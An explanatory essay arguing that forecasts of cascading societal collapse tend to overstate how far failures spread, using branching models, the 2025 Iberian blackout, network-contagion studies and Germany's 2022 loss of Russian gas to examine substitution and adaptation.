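# Why forecasts of cascading societal collapse often overestimate propagation and underestimate adaptation

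## What a forecast of cascading collapse claims

A forecast of cascading societal collapse holds that a failure in one part of a society will spread to the parts that depend on it, and from those to others, until the society can no longer feed, supply or govern itself. The first failure might be a pandemic, a run on the banks, a long power cut or a war that closes a shipping lane. The basic reasoning is sound, because supermarkets need lorries, lorries need diesel, refineries need electricity, and all of them need banks that can process payments. Some accounts of how artificial intelligence could do great harm use the same reasoning. A threat model is an explicit, step-by-step account of how a harm would come about, and one that relies on cascading failure can be no more accurate than its estimate of how far failures spread.

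### The parts of the forecast

The British fuel protests of September 2000 showed most parts of a forecast cascade on a small scale. David Korowicz, a physicist who works on large-scale risk, describes them in a 2013 paper on pandemics, reprinted in Slope of Hope's *From Cascading Complexity To Systemic Collapse*. Lorry drivers angry about fuel duty blockaded refineries and distribution depots. Within two days, about half of the country's petrol stations had run dry. By the fifth day, when the protest ended, supermarket shelves were emptying, hospitals had begun to offer only emergency care, and large parts of manufacturing were close to shutting down.

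The blockade was the trigger. Direct damage is what the initial shock itself destroys or stops, in this case the deliveries that never left the depots. Propagation is the further loss that occurs because other parts depended on what failed, such as the cancelled hospital appointments. A cascade is a sequence in which one part's failure causes others that depend on it to fail.

Adaptation is any change that people, firms or governments make after a shock, or in expectation of it, that reduces the loss. Ministers who pressed the drivers to give up were adapting. Substitution is a form of adaptation in which a firm replaces a missing input, supplier, product or worker with another. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero where no replacement is possible. A buffer is a stock or spare capacity that covers a shortfall until it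 runs out. Lorry traffic at the height of the protest was only 10 to 12 per cent below average, presumably because most lorries still had fuel in their tanks. Buffers give people time to adapt. In tight coupling, a connection is so fast or has so little slack that nobody has time to intervene before failure passes along it.

Failure can be widespread without having spread from one part of a system to another. In a common-mode failure, many parts fail at once because they share the same flaw or supplier. For example, if a virus keeps a fifth of the staff at home in every firm in a country, the firms all fall short together, but no firm has brought down another.

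Korowicz judged that Britain was within days of a severe food crisis and widespread breakdown during the 2000 fuel protest. The protest ended before then, so his judgment can't be tested. Much of the argument about cascades concerns this unobserved period between the first visible damage and the predicted collapse.

### What counts as collapse

Here, collapse means a large and lasting loss of a society's ability to feed, supply and govern itself. Scholars disagree about the definition. *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change* (Steel, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main candidates and finds that most would count some welcome changes as collapses. In 1988 the anthropologist Joseph Tainter defined collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". That definition would include the Byzantine Empire's cuts to its government in the seventh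 century, which Tainter himself later said saved the empire. Steel and colleagues instead propose a "pervasive and difficult-to-reverse loss of basic functionality", where "pervasive" means affecting most of the population. Under their definition, a three-day power cut after a storm is not a collapse, and neither is the failure of a central government if other organisations still meet people's needs.

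Under either wording, a recession is not a collapse, because the water still runs and shops still restock even as output drops and people lose their jobs. An outage is not a collapse either, because the basic service it stops comes back. Hardship can last for years and ruin many lives while the society keeps its capacity to function. When forecasts are scored, a forecast of collapse was wrong if only a recession followed, however deep, and a forecast of recession should not be counted as a failed forecast of collapse.

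Forecasts also differ on how quickly collapse would happen. Korowicz writes of days and weeks. Steel, Phillips and colleagues, in *A forward-looking approach to climate change and the risk of societal collapse*, assume that it would be a lengthy process, and Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo (2022), in *Climate change and the threat to civilization*, allow for a century or more. A quick recovery from a single shock is evidence against a fast collapse but very little evidence against a slow one.

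### Korowicz's argument

The fullest statement of the fast version is *Trade Off*, a study that Korowicz (2012) wrote for a risk consultancy and Feasta, an Irish foundation for the economics of sustainability. In it, a disorderly break-up of the euro triggers the collapse. The energy writer Alice Friedemann reprints about half of the text in *Korowicz*. The steps are as follows.

A government defaults, and savers there and in neighbouring countries rush to withdraw their money. Banks hoard cash and stop issuing letters of credit, the bank promises that let an exporter ship goods before the buyer has paid. Korowicz says more than 90 per cent of international shipping relies on these letters. Without them importers cannot pay, so shops and factories cannot restock, and because firms hold only a few days of supplies, shelves and production lines empty fast. Factories in other countries then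 run out of components and stop too. Their lost output turns more loans bad and weakens confidence in money, which brings down more banks and cuts off more trade, so the financial and supply-chain failures keep making each other worse. The summary in Resilience's *Trade Off* (2012) puts a food crisis "within days" in the countries hit first, and suggests that the damage could become irreversible in as little as three weeks.

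Korowicz had a precedent for the first turn of the loop. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, letters of credit froze briefly and an index of bulk shipping rates fell by more than 90 per cent. Central banks and governments stepped in and trade resumed. He expected a second rescue to fail because interest rates were already very low, governments were now close to default, and confidence was weaker. In a 2026 model from the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, contagion between banks raises the systemic financial risk that individual firms pose by 12 to 28 per cent. That increase is meaningful but well short of runaway, although the model covers firms that cannot repay loans, not a currency that breaks apart.

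In *We Need to Talk About Catastrophic Global Risk* (Resilience, 1 March 2020), Korowicz uses the example of an operation that needs five specialist surgeons to argue that losing a few inputs can stop a much larger process. If one surgeon falls ill, the other four cannot carry out 80 per cent of the procedure, so the whole operation stops. He connects this to Liebig's law of the minimum, a principle from nineteenth-century agriculture which holds that the scarcest nutrient limits a plant's growth, however plentiful the others are. In economic terms, the elasticity of substitution between the inputs is zero.

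The two comparisons are less alike than Korowicz suggests. In the simplest form of Liebig's law, a plant with four-fifths of the nitrogen it needs grows to about four-fifths of its size, whereas a surgical team missing a fifth of its members achieves nothing. His conclusion about society depends on the surgical team's rule holding at large scale, but a hospital that loses one team can often postpone that operation and go on with the rest.

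Korowicz's 2013 pandemic paper puts numbers on the analogy. He assumes that most employees can stay away, work from home or hand their job to someone else, but that a few specialists cannot. If a factory depends on six such specialist roles, a share *a* of the staff is absent, and *k* people can fill each role, the chance that at least one role is empty is 1 − (1 − *a*^*k*)^6. He calculates that with one spare for each specialist and a fifth of the staff absent, the factory still has about a 20 per cent chance of stopping.

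| People able to fill each role | Chance of stopping, 20% absent | Chance of stopping, 40% absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 22% | 65% |
| 3 | 5% | 33% |

Each extra person who can do the job greatly reduces the risk, so a forecast built on this reasoning depends on how many such people there are, which outsiders rarely know. The right-hand column still supports Korowicz, because under a large enough shock there is a one-in-three chance of failure even with two spares. The formula also treats absences as independent, which understates the risk because colleagues who share an office tend to fall ill together. But it leaves out adaptations that would lower the risk, such as a retired specialist coming back for a month or a simpler product that needs only four of the six.

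Korowicz models the spread of failure from one firm to the next with the logistic equation, the S-shaped curve that biologists use for a population growing until it runs out of room. Its standard form is d*I*/d*t* = (*I*/*T*)(1 − *I*/*L*), where *I* is the number of firms and services that have failed, *L* is the number connected to one another, and *T* is how long stocks last. He assumes that the economy recovers if the number of initial failures is below a critical level. Above that level, *I* always climbs to *L*, the point at which everything has failed, because in the equation no failed firm reopens.

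If firms instead reopen after an average repair time *R*, the equation gains a term, −*I*/*R*, and the outcome depends on how fast repair is relative to depletion. The failures die out if *R* is shorter than *T*, but about half the network stays down if *R* is twice *T*. Korowicz called the time to repair critically important in *Trade Off*, but it can enter his equation only through the threshold.

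He accepts that economies adapt. Given how much could go wrong, he wrote in 2012, "the astounding thing is that there is so little failure", and he credited fast transport, communication and stable money, which let firms find replacements quickly. But he argues that replacement has limits. Some complex goods have only one or two suppliers in the world, and a large enough shock could damage the transport and finance that firms would need to find others. The dispute is therefore about whether failures would spread faster than firms can adapt, and at what size of shock.

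In March 2020, with a real shock to discuss, he expected slower growth and a greater chance of financial crisis. He placed runaway contagion at "the furthest extreme" and called it "very unlikely". In that outcome, failures in supply chains and finance worsen each other until the flow of goods effectively stops.

### Forecasts, scenarios and warnings

That essay contains a forecast, a scenario and a warning, and a reader who scores them all alike will misjudge its author.

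A forecast states that something will happen, or how probable it is. Korowicz wrote that the recovery from COVID-19 would be slow, which is wrong if the recovery was not slow, though people can disagree about what counts as slow. Probabilities are harder to test. If a forecaster gives collapse a 5 per cent chance and no collapse follows, that one result shows very little. Testing the forecaster takes many such forecasts, to see whether events given a 5 per cent chance happen about one time in twenty. Someone who called collapse "very unlikely" in 2020 gave no number but clearly expected the world economy to survive, so its survival does not refute them.

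A conditional scenario describes what would follow if a certain event happened first. Most of *Trade Off* is a scenario of this kind, in which food runs short within days if the euro breaks up in disorder and the banks fail with it. Such a scenario is wrong if the condition is met but the consequences don't follow. The euro has not broken up, so the full sequence remains untested, though researchers can check single steps, such as how long factories keep running after a supplier stops. Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo describe collapse in a few vulnerable places, a "broken world" of widespread collapses, and a global collapse, and state that these scenarios "are not predictions".

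Readers easily drop the condition. *The Joy of National Default*, a 2012 review of *Trade Off* in Resilience, presented it as showing that financial collapse leads "inexorably" to political and economic collapse. Korowicz had also blurred the distinction between a conditional claim and a forecast. He called a large, globalised financial and monetary crisis "likely" and wrote that a catastrophic shock could come within the decade. The first claim is a forecast, and the absence of a global financial breakdown in the 2010s counts against it.

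A warning is meant to change what people do. In 2020 Korowicz called for emergency plans that would work for any hazard, and for involving citizens in preparation as the Nordic and Baltic countries do. If no collapse follows, that alone doesn't refute the warning, because people may have prevented the collapse by acting on it, making the forecast self-defeating. The warning was mistaken if the danger was never there, or if the precautions cost more than the risk they removed. A warning without a date is hard to test against either standard. After Storm Éowyn hit Ireland, Korowicz again discussed preparation for systemic shocks in The Journal's *How can Ireland prepare for future storms and other risks?* (2025). Preparing may well be good advice, but it would also help in ordinary storms, so the advice can be good even if no global cascade is near.

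### The claim under test

The claim to test against the record is that, for a given amount of direct damage, forecasters tend to predict more further loss than occurs.

The opening condition separates errors about the size of a shock from errors about its spread. Suppose a forecaster expects a shock to stop 4 per cent of a country's output directly and another 8 per cent through spread. The shock turns out milder, and stops 2 per cent directly and 4 per cent through spread. The total loss is half the forecast because the forecaster overestimated the size of the shock. The forecast of spread was correct, at two units of further loss for each unit of direct damage. Had the direct damage been 4 per cent as expected and the further loss only 1 per cent, the case would support the claim. This separation is especially important for pandemics, because a virus can be milder than forecasters feared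 for reasons unrelated to supply chains.

The claim that these forecasts tend to overestimate further losses is wrong if, across comparable cases, the losses matched or exceeded the predictions about as often as they fell short. Even if the claim is right, the totals alone cannot show whether failures had little tendency to spread or people worked hard to stop them. Distinguishing the two requires evidence of what firms, households and governments did. A tendency to overestimate also doesn't settle how much to worry, because a forecaster could overestimate slightly nine times and miss a catastrophe the tenth time.

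Showing that forecasts of collapse often overestimate propagation requires evidence of errors in both directions. A collection of extreme forecasts will contain mostly overestimates whatever the world is like, because an extreme forecast has more room to be too high than too low. The evidence must therefore include cases where people expected little spread and got a great deal. Insurance Journal (2009) quotes a 2005 paper by Raghuram Rajan, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, saying that changes in finance might have created "a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown". Three years later a banking crisis spread through the world economy. One crisis doesn't show that Rajan was wrong to call the probability small, but a list of false alarms would omit the case.

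Writers on collapse select cases the opposite way. Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo complain that discussions of how climate change could bring down a society tend to overlook successful adaptation, such as cities on sinking ground that built sea defences and stayed where they were. Without a full list of forecasts, "often" can't refer to a percentage, but it can mean that overestimates outnumber underestimates among cases chosen by the size of the shock, regardless of how the forecast turned out.

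## Propagation: how failures spread and how far they usually get

Branching models, which epidemiologists use for outbreaks, give the simplest measure of spread. If each failure causes *R* more on average, the first leads to *R* failures, those lead to *R*², and so on. The expected total is 1 + *R* + *R*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *R*) when *R* is below 1.

| *R* | Expected total, including the first failure | Expected failures at the fourth step | Expected total if every link transmits a fifth less |
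|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.06 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.41 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| 1.2 | no limit | 2.1 | 25 |

Small adaptations can have large effects when *R* is near 1. If a fifth of the firms that would have failed have a second supplier or enough stock, *R* falls from 0.95 to 0.76 and the expected total number of failures falls from 20 to about 4, even though nobody has blocked the cascade at any particular point. The same sensitivity makes totals hard to forecast. Someone who estimates *R* at 0.95 when it is really 0.9 predicts twice the true total, and someone who makes the opposite mistake predicts half of it.

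When *R* is above 1, each step tends to be larger than the one before, and the cascade can grow until nothing is left to fail, though it may still die out early by chance. If the number of failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for independent chance events, about 69 per cent of cascades that start from a single failure at *R* = 1.2 die out. Cascades that start with dozens of separate failures almost never do.

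The average cascade is also much larger than the typical one. With the same distribution and *R* at 0.95, half of all cascades end after one or two failures and about six in seven end at or below the average of 20, while a few run into the hundreds. A forecaster who correctly predicted the average would therefore look too pessimistic most of the time. Power engineers usually describe blackout sizes as heavy-tailed in this way, meaning that very large blackouts are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Where losses follow that pattern, many overestimates are only weak evidence that forecasters are biased.

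The formula also treats *R* as fixed. In practice, it falls as people adapt or once the most exposed parts have failed, and it rises if each failure puts more strain on the parts still working.

### How far failures travel between infrastructures

Dutch researchers built a database of infrastructure failures from daily news reports. By June 2009 it held more than 4,500 serious disruptions worldwide (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010, *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies*). Members of the same team then used news reports to test the common belief that cascades between infrastructures are rare, unpredictable and potentially catastrophic. *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (Van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011) found that cascades were not rare, but that most stopped quickly and that they followed a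 few one-way paths around energy and telecommunications.

The depth of these cascades is evidence about *R*. In *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures*, Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues (2016) summarise the news-based statistics as showing that infrastructures four or five steps from the first failure are rarely affected. If *R* were 0.95, every five incidents would produce about four failures at the fourth step. If it were 0.5, at most one incident in sixteen would get that far, which fits "rarely" much better.

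Stergiopoulos and colleagues use the example of a 2004 flood in Rome, which caused a wide but shallow cascade. A burst pipe flooded a major telecommunications site, and the water stopped the backup generators from starting and damaged the batteries. Fiumicino airport closed its check-in and baggage services, banks and post offices slowed down, a press agency had trouble sending data, and many people lost their phone connections. The city's electricity distributor lost its remote monitoring and control. All of these services depended directly on the flooded site, so the failure reached many places but spread only one step.

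The one-way spread of these failures matters as much as their short reach. Korowicz's forecast depends on a loop in which failures in banking and trade make each other worse. If a power cut stops trains but the stopped trains don't cause more power cuts, the damage can be severe without reinforcing itself.

The database relies on news reports, and journalists notice a closed airport more readily than a factory that runs short of parts two weeks later, so it probably misses some slow and distant effects. It also leaves out many failures that a backup contained before anyone noticed, and counting those would lower the estimate of *R*. A larger problem is that most entries are ordinary incidents, in which repair crews, fuel and money were available from outside. Van Eeten and colleagues concluded that their findings weaken the case for more intrusive public oversight of infrastructure. That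 conclusion goes too far if rare large events cause most of the harm, because we can learn little about those events from thousands of ordinary incidents.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply in less than half a minute. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of operators and regulators to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) traces the blackout to excessive voltage, the first such case in Europe, and identifies several interacting causes.

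Voltage on a grid rises when there is too much reactive power, a part of the electrical flow that does no useful work. Generators help to hold voltage down by absorbing it. Shortly after noon, operators calmed two periods of unstable power flows between Spain and the rest of Europe. Their measures also raised the voltage in Spain, though it stayed within the permitted range. At 12:32:57, 355 megawatts of generation in Granada disconnected. Within twenty seconds, another 727 megawatts had disconnected in Badajoz and 928 more across five provinces, from Huelva in the south-west to Segovia, north of Madrid. Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and caused protective equipment to switch off more generators. By 12:33:24 the whole Iberian system was down.

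Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the lost demand at 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. Together that is nearly ninety times the initial loss of 355 megawatts. *R* was well above 1 for those 27 seconds.

This was a clear example of tight coupling. Spain had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators had to switch it on by hand, and about 42 per cent of that equipment's capacity was still disconnected at 12:32. The automatic defence plans of both countries did activate, but they work by cutting off some customers, which helps when there is too little power but could not stop a cascade caused by high voltage.

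The cascade stopped at the French border. Protective devices cut the lines across the Pyrenees at 12:33:21, a small area of south-west France lost power very briefly, and the rest of Europe saw no significant disturbance. According to ENTSO-E (2025), France was sending power back to Spain over one of these lines by 12:44, and Morocco reconnected at 13:04. Several Spanish hydroelectric plants restarted without outside power. In Portugal, the two plants equipped to do this failed at first and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored after just under twelve hours, and Spain's after about fifteen and a half. By 7:00 the next morning, Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had restored 99.95 per cent of demand.

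The failure spread beyond the grid to almost everything that needed mains electricity. Pastucha reports in *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe* that all trains and metros stopped, most flights did not leave, and telecommunications traffic fell by 83 per cent. Petrol stations could not pump fuel, and people had trouble reaching the emergency number. No Spanish region's ambulance service had a specific plan for a power cut, according to *Blackout in Spain*, an analysis of emergency medical services.

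Officials confirmed eight deaths from the blackout, but *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 additional deaths in Spain from the day of the blackout to two days after it, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. The estimate compares recorded deaths with the number a statistical model predicted for the same days without a blackout. Most of the additional deaths were among women aged 85 and over. The study found no clear increase in Portugal. It also found no clear increase in Spain over the full week, perhaps because some of those who died were so frail that they would have died within days anyway.

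These are serious harms, but they did not set off further failures. Powell (2025), in *Spain, Portugal count toll from mass blackout*, reports that Spain's main business lobby put the cost at €1.6 billion, or 0.1 per cent of annual output. That equals about nine hours of the country's average production, and the power cut lasted around ten. The lobby published this estimate within two days, too early to include slow effects, but it suggests that most economic losses ended when the power came back. A week without electricity would be a much harder test, because backup batteries and generator fuel would run out.

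### Models of interdependent networks

Much of the theoretical case for sudden collapse goes back to a model in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009). The model pairs each member of one network with a member of another, such as a power station with the computer that controls it, and if one fails, so does the other. A station or computer also fails if it is cut off from the main cluster of its own network. Removing some stations therefore disables their computers, which cuts other computers off from the main cluster and disables their stations too. This repeats until nothing more fails.

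A random network whose points have four links on average keeps a connected core until about 75 per cent of its points are gone. When two such networks depend on each other, removing about 39 per cent is enough to destroy both. The pair also fails more abruptly. A single network's core shrinks gradually to nothing, but the pair's shared core still holds about 31 per cent of all points just before the threshold and vanishes just after it, so there would be little warning of collapse in a society built like this.

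The model allows no adjustment. It has no batteries, no repairs and no way for a station to run without its computer, so its result depends on an assumption that is often false of real systems. In Rome, the electricity distributor lost remote control of its equipment, but the account of the incident lists no resulting power cut.

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, tested how much this assumption matters. They took a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 substations and other connection points, linked varying shares of them to a communication network, and knocked out 5 per cent at random. In the simple version, which followed Buldyrev and colleagues, more links between the networks always made the cascades worse. Korkali's team then calculated how electricity would flow, because when a line fails,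 its load moves to parallel lines, which may overload in turn. They also let a control centre use the communication network to spot overloads and reduce supply or demand before more lines failed.

They ran this physical model in three forms:

- Communication equipment has reliable batteries and survives a power cut. More coupling made the grid safer.
- Communication equipment may fail when its local power does, with a probability that depends on how much power is lost. More coupling still made the grid safer.
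- A generator or customer disconnects at once if its communication link fails. More coupling made the grid more fragile.

The result reverses because the links carry help as well as damage, and the simple model includes only the damage. But a more physically realistic model doesn't always predict less damage. When Korkali and colleagues modelled the grid alone, it was much more vulnerable with realistic power flows than in a model where failure spreads only between neighbours, because a failed line can overload another line hundreds of miles away.

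They regard the third form as unrealistic because it departs from normal engineering standards. The Iberian blackout gives some reason to doubt this judgment, because the expert panel found many generators whose protection settings did not match the applicable requirements or the system's needs. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that every link follows the standard. Even so, the adjustment in these models is narrower than in real life, since it is automatic and happens within the cascade, with no repair crews or improvising operators.

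A third approach gives an intermediate result. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) uses a model based on connected power grids, in which the only adjustment is that a neighbouring network can take up extra load. A modest number of connections cut one network's chance of a large cascade by 70 per cent, but beyond a certain point more connections raised the danger again. In Korkali and colleagues' models, by contrast, either no coupling or full coupling was best. This disagreement is a reason to distrust any general claim that more connections make a society more fragile or safer, since much depends on what happens at each link when the other side fails.

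### Firms and banks

Firms pass failures to one another too, usually over days or months rather than seconds. Earthquakes are a useful test because their direct damage is confined to a known area. If a factory far from that area cuts production because a supplier inside it has stopped, that loss is propagation. Fialkowski, Diem and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven econo-financial stress-testing framework*, cite three studies of the 2011 earthquake in Japan as evidence that spread between firms can be severe. Severe spread can still be limited. At *R* = 0.8, for example, the cascade ends even though propagation makes up four-fifths of the total loss.

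Fialkowski and colleagues developed the Complexity Science Hub's model of how contagion between banks adds to the risk that individual firms pose. They also examined how much contagion between firms worsens contagion between banks. They used Hungarian records of 243,339 firms and about 1.1 million supply links, along with banks' loans to firms and to each other. A simulated shock first cuts the output of some firms. Their customers lose inputs and their suppliers lose orders, and the losses spread through the network until output settles. Firms with large enough losses default on their loans, and the weakened banks may then fail to repay other banks.

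The team ran 1,001 versions of the COVID-19 shock, with the supply links and without them. Including the links raised the losses from contagion between banks by 70 per cent, so contagion that would have cost 10 million euros without them costs 17 million with them. Banks' total losses need not rise by 70 per cent, because they also include the loans that firms default on directly. The more worrying result, in the Complexity Science Hub's summary, is that extreme losses become much more likely, which average losses alone would not show.

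The model allows for some adjustment by separating essential inputs from non-essential ones, so a bakery that loses its flour is in much more trouble than one that loses its cleaning contractor. But it uses the supply network as it stood in 2019, which leaves little room for firms to find new suppliers during the crisis and probably overstates the spread. Another simplification has the opposite effect, because losses pass from firms to banks but not back, so banks in trouble never cut off credit to healthy firms. The 70 per cent figure is therefore no evidence for or against the effect of banks on firms, which is the part of Korowicz's loop that matters most to his forecast.

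Zlata Tabachová led work that used an earlier version of the model, without contagion between banks, to test what a government could do. Complexity Science Hub's *Model Reveals Supply Chain Risks Pose Major Threat to Financial Stability* describes the work. In a supply chain shock, banks could lose up to five times as much as conventional credit models predict, because those models leave out the links between firms. As a rough comparison, a fivefold multiplier corresponds to *R* = 0.8 in the branching model. A very small number of firms could each trigger losses, mostly indirect, of up to 22 per cent of the banking system's equity, the capital that absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders are hit.

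Tabachová and colleagues ran a simulation based on the pandemic in which bank losses reached as much as 6 per cent of equity without intervention. They then simulated giving emergency cash to firms that were solvent but could not pay their immediate bills. Support worth only 0.5 per cent of bank equity removed more than 80 per cent of the losses because it stopped defaults before they could cause others, much as a small reduction in *R* removes most of a long cascade.

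A real government would probably get less for its money. The researchers could target support precisely because they knew almost every supply link in Hungary. Austria and many other countries lack such data, so their governments would have to help many firms that didn't need it. Fialkowski thinks governments prevented a major financial crash during the pandemic, but "at enormous financial cost".

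## Substitution: the German gas cut-off of 2022

In the Hungarian models, firms have little chance to replace a supplier that fails, so the models don't show how much replacement would have helped. Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 is a well-documented test. A few months before Russia cut off the gas, economists and industrialists argued in public about what a cut-off would do, and they disagreed largely about substitution.

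### The forecasts

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany got about 55 per cent of its gas from Russia and had no terminal of its own for liquefied natural gas (LNG), the form in which gas is shipped. The government had to decide whether to stop buying Russian gas as a sanction. On 31 March Martin Brudermüller, chief executive of the chemical company BASF, asked in a newspaper interview, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" He thought a cut-off could bring Germany's worst crisis since the Second World War.

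Many Germans feared that a gas cut-off would cascade along the supply chain. Glassworks, which need a great deal of gas, would stop making bottles, drug companies would have nothing to put medicines in, and hospitals would run short. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) lists the forecasts made in spring 2022. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted that output would fall by 6 to 12 per cent, and the head of an industry-funded institute warned of up to three million more unemployed. Germany's central bank, which had no such sponsor, predicted a fall of 5.1 per cent.

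*What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) had already given a much lower estimate on 7 March, less than two weeks after the invasion. It forecast that a cut-off would reduce German output by between 0.5 and 3 per cent in the first year, compared with a year in which the gas kept flowing. Benjamin Moll and Moritz Schularick, who co-wrote the paper, later gave the range as 1 to 3 per cent. The chancellor, Olaf Scholz, said on television that such use of mathematical models was irresponsible, and his government kept buying the gas. Russia cut deliveries through the main pipeline, Nord Stream 1, in June and stopped them on 31 August. Explosions wrecked the pipeline four weeks later.

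Even the worst of these figures would have meant a recession rather than a collapse, although a 12 per cent fall would have been nearly three times as deep as the fall in the first year of the pandemic. The case is therefore a better test of how far failures spread than of whether societies collapse.

### How output depends on gas

The most pessimistic assumption is that every product needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so that a tonne of glass takes a set amount of gas and nothing can replace it. Economists call this Leontief production. Under this assumption, an economy with 20 per cent less gas makes 20 per cent less of everything. Output would fall this much even though gas accounted for only about 1 per cent of German spending, because a fifth of the workers and machines would have nothing to do without the missing gas.

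To allow for substitution, economists often use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

*Y* = [*aG*^(−*r*) + (1 − *a*)]^(−1/*r*), where *r* = (1 − *s*)/*s*

Here *Y* is output and *G* is the gas supply, both as fractions of their normal levels. *a* is gas's normal share of spending, here 0.01, and *s* is the elasticity of substitution between gas and everything else. The formula holds all other inputs, such as labour and machinery, at their normal levels.

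Suppose *s* is 0.05, which makes *r* equal to 19, and the gas supply falls to 0.8. Then 0.8^(−19) is about 69. Multiplying by 0.01 gives 0.69, adding 0.99 gives 1.68, and raising that to the power −1/19 gives 0.973. Output falls by 2.7 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if no substitution were possible. Moll and colleagues use this example to argue that even a very small ability to substitute leads to a very different outcome from none at all.

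The example depends heavily on the size of the cut. The same formula gives these losses of output for other cuts and elasticities:

| Elasticity of substitution | 20% less gas | 30% less gas | 50% less gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed recipe) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

At an elasticity of 0.05, the economy can lose about a fifth of its gas with fairly little loss of output. Beyond that, gas becomes a bottleneck, and as the cut deepens from 30 to 50 per cent, each further percentage point of gas lost lowers output by about 1.25 points. At an elasticity of 0.2, the bottleneck appears only when about two-thirds of the gas has gone. Experience with a small shortage is therefore a poor guide to a large one, because output can fall much faster once gas becomes a bottleneck.

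The table also shows that the two camps were separated by a small difference in assumed elasticity. Bachmann and colleagues estimated that after other suppliers had provided what extra gas they could, and power stations had switched to coal, the rest of the economy would have 30 per cent less gas. Their detailed model, which covers 30 industries in 40 countries, gave a loss of only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. For a worst case, they used the simple formula with an elasticity of 0.1, which gives 2.3 per cent, and rounded up to 3 to allow for omitted effects. An elasticity of 0.05 would have given 11 per cent, close to the most pessimistic studies, so a forecaster could expect a loss of that size without believing that substitution was impossible.

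They knew this and warned in their appendix that the losses were "extremely sensitive" to how easily firms could replace energy. They had some grounds for choosing 0.1, which looked cautious because a review of hundreds of earlier estimates put the figure for gas at about 0.18 within a year. But those estimates mostly come from ordinary price changes, and nobody had measured what happens when a large industrial country loses its main supplier.

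Prices provide a second check. If firms pay for gas what the last unit of it adds to production, then in the case with the 11 per cent loss, gas would account for about 90 per cent of all spending in the economy. Almost anyone who could heat a building or a furnace another way would switch long before gas reached that share. Moll and colleagues recommend this test for any forecast of a supply shock. It is a good test, but it is weaker if a government rations gas and holds the price down.

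### Time, and the difference between a factory and an economy

Elasticities grow with time. Several firms converted glass furnaces from gas to oil, or prepared to, within months, though none could have done so overnight. The review that found an elasticity of 0.18 within a year found 0.68 over longer periods. In the table, a 50 per cent cut reduces output by 36 per cent when the elasticity is 0.05, but by only 3.4 per cent when it is 0.2. Stored gas can therefore limit losses more by giving firms time to substitute than by replacing the lost supply.

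Industrialists who said they could not do without gas were often right about their own plants, but an economy can substitute for gas even if no factory in it can. Suppose half a country's glass furnaces burn only gas and half burn only oil. If gas runs short, the gas furnaces stop, the oil furnaces run longer hours, and bottle makers buy from the oil furnaces instead. The country has then replaced gas with oil without any furnace changing fuel. Customers can also buy finished glass from abroad, which amounts to importing the gas used to make it. One German study that Moll and colleagues cite found that only 300 products accounted for about 90 per cent of industry's gas use, and that firms trade most of them heavily on world markets.

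Imports break the chain from glassworks to hospital. The glassworks still loses its production, but the bottle maker next in line can use imported glass and doesn't have to stop.

### Hulten's theorem and its limits

A simple rule also supported the optimists. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that in an efficient economy, a small shock to one producer changes total output by the size of the shock times that producer's sales as a share of GDP. By this rule, losing 20 per cent of an input worth 1 per cent of GDP reduces output by 0.2 per cent. This holds because firms in such an economy buy gas up to the point where one more unit is worth only what it costs. Losing that last unit therefore reduces the value of output by only the unit's price, wherever in the supply chain the loss occurs.

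As more gas disappears, however, firms have to give up uses that are worth far more than the old price. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) points out that Hulten's theorem is only a first approximation, which gets worse as shocks grow. The paper compares Walmart with the American electricity industry, each with sales of about 4 per cent of GDP. The theorem implies that equal shocks to the two would do equal harm, but a large shock to electricity would do more, because few things can replace it, while shoppers can go to another store. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, the theorem gives a loss of 0.23 per cent of world output, which rises to 0.61 per cent after allowing for the increase in oil's share of spending.

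The rule is exact only if the elasticity is 1, as in the bottom row of the table. At an elasticity of 0.05, the loss from a 20 per cent cut is more than ten times the rule's estimate. Dismissing a threatened input because it is a tiny part of GDP is the opposite mistake to Brudermüller's, and it could be the more damaging one if the shock is large enough.

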